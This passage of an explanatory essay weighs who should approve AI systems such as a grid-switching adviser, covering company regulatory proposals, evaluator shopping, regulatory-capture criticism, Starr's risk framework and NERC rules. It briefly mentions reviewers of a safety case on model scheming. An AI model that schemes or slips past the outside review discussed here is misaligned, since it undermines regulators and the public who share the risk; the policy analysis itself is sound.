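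Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's proposal from the same period also included outside evaluation, but the evaluator could only advise, so the company could release the model anyway, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need to work, including definitions of the thresholds, did not yet exist.

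Companies that choose their own auditors have a reason to choose lenient ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would counter this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. A state commission could do the same for utilities' safety cases by keeping a list of qualified engineers and picking the reviewer itself, at the utility's expense. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but an adviser whom somebody else had chosen might have been less willing to accept it.

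David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks had already dismissed the alarm about AI as a political ploy (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026) and told CBS News that developers are responsible for making their technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies may want rules to keep out new competitors.

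The suspicion is reasonable. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $20 million spends a quarter. The maker of a grid adviser is much more likely to resemble the second firm. But a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, as airlines benefit from rules that ground badly maintained aircraft. Sacks's alternative also leaves the decision with the party whose threshold in the table was 4.8 percent.

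Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should then be allowed to police itself, especially under a plan written by the company that is winning. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, responded favourably to the first version of the plan in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

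The White House has so far relied on agreements. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The commitments behind both dates are voluntary. None of the six companies is a utility, and an audit of a developer's internal controls wouldn't examine how a customer uses the developer's model on a grid.

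### Whether AI gets an easier standard

Khlaaf and Myers West think the deeper problem is that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy was limited to estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Society, through its elected representatives and regulators, would then decide how much of that risk to accept.

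The distinction matters because people disagree about how to add up harm. In Starr's example, a year of disability for one person and a single day for each of 365 people add up to the same number of days, but most people would consider the first much worse. An engineer can supply the number of days but has no special authority to say how to weigh them. The same question arises when operators choose between cutting off one district for six hours and six districts for an hour each.

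Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now set safety targets and also judge whether their own systems meet them, which lowers the standard. They contrast numerical targets, such as safety integrity levels, with claims in frontier safety frameworks that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which give no probability and do not define catastrophe. They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has already set. They say companies justify the lower standard by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

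The criticism of the procedure is convincing, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case later found the same lack of a numerical target. It is less clear whether AI in infrastructure is held to a lower standard in practice. The April 2025 paper does not compare the failure rates of AI systems with those of the equipment they replace. Utilities can also install a conventional alarm program in a control room without a published failure target, as apparently happened in Ohio before the 2003 blackout.

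Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they exclude human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI fails differently from people and less predictably. That is true, and it is why a company should count rare blackouts as well as ordinary errors. They add that Starr and others didn't compare technology with human error, because people couldn't do the work of the systems being studied. Starr instead proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to the level of everyday risks that people normally accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. But operators can do the switching adviser's work, and if they would black out the city more often without it than with it, refusing to make the comparison leaves the city less safe.

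In the earlier calculations, the company chose its own target for the grid adviser of one dangerous recommendation in 10,000. Under Starr's division of labour, a body that answers to the city should choose that target, and the company's engineers should estimate whether the adviser meets it.

### Who would approve the grid adviser today

Suppose the grid company is in New York and wants to put the adviser into its control room. The developer can sell it without anyone's approval, and the company's managers approve the purchase. The Public Service Commission may examine the cost when the company asks to recover it from customers, but by then the adviser will probably be in use, and the commission will be asking whether the money was well spent.

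The reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which Congress made enforceable after the 2003 blackout, are the nearest thing to a national rulebook. They require a company to authorise and document changes to important control-room computers, and to check that a change doesn't weaken their security. They don't cover the quality of the software's advice. They also apply mainly to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A company could argue that this excludes advisory software that runs on a separate screen and has no connection to the breakers, even though an operator could act on a bad recommendation from it within two minutes.

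NERC requires operators to pass an examination and hold a certificate before directing the grid in real time, and it requires their company to assess the state of its system at least every 30 minutes. The company is responsible for keeping lines within their limits, whoever suggested the switching. An AI adviser can influence the same decisions without a certificate. A regulator could close part of this gap fairly cheaply by testing the adviser too, perhaps on a few thousand simulated emergencies that the developer has never seen.

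After installing the adviser, the company includes it in its next report to the commission. If the developer then replaces the model, no outsider has to approve the new version. If the company later lets the adviser operate breakers automatically in one district, NERC's security rules clearly apply, because the adviser is now connected to the control system. But no public body would have to approve that step either, although it increases the possible damage more than any other step in the rollout.

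At a British nuclear site, by contrast, the regulator could insist on approving such a change. In the EU after December 2027, the developer might have to complete its own assessment if the adviser counts as a safety component. Under any of these arrangements, the residents of the neighbouring district, who share the risk of an overload, would have no say except through a regulator.

Requiring a regulator's approval for every recommendation tool in every control room would be excessive. The company is best placed to decide whether its operators should see a tool's advice, provided that a reviewer it didn't choose has examined the safety case and someone outside the company has set the risk target. Automatic control should need the regulator's approval, because no operator checks a decision before it reaches the breakers, and the company would bear much less of the loss than the city. A regulator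 that had to approve only the move to automatic control, and any later expansion of it, might receive one or two applications from each utility over several years, few enough for a small engineering staff to read properly.
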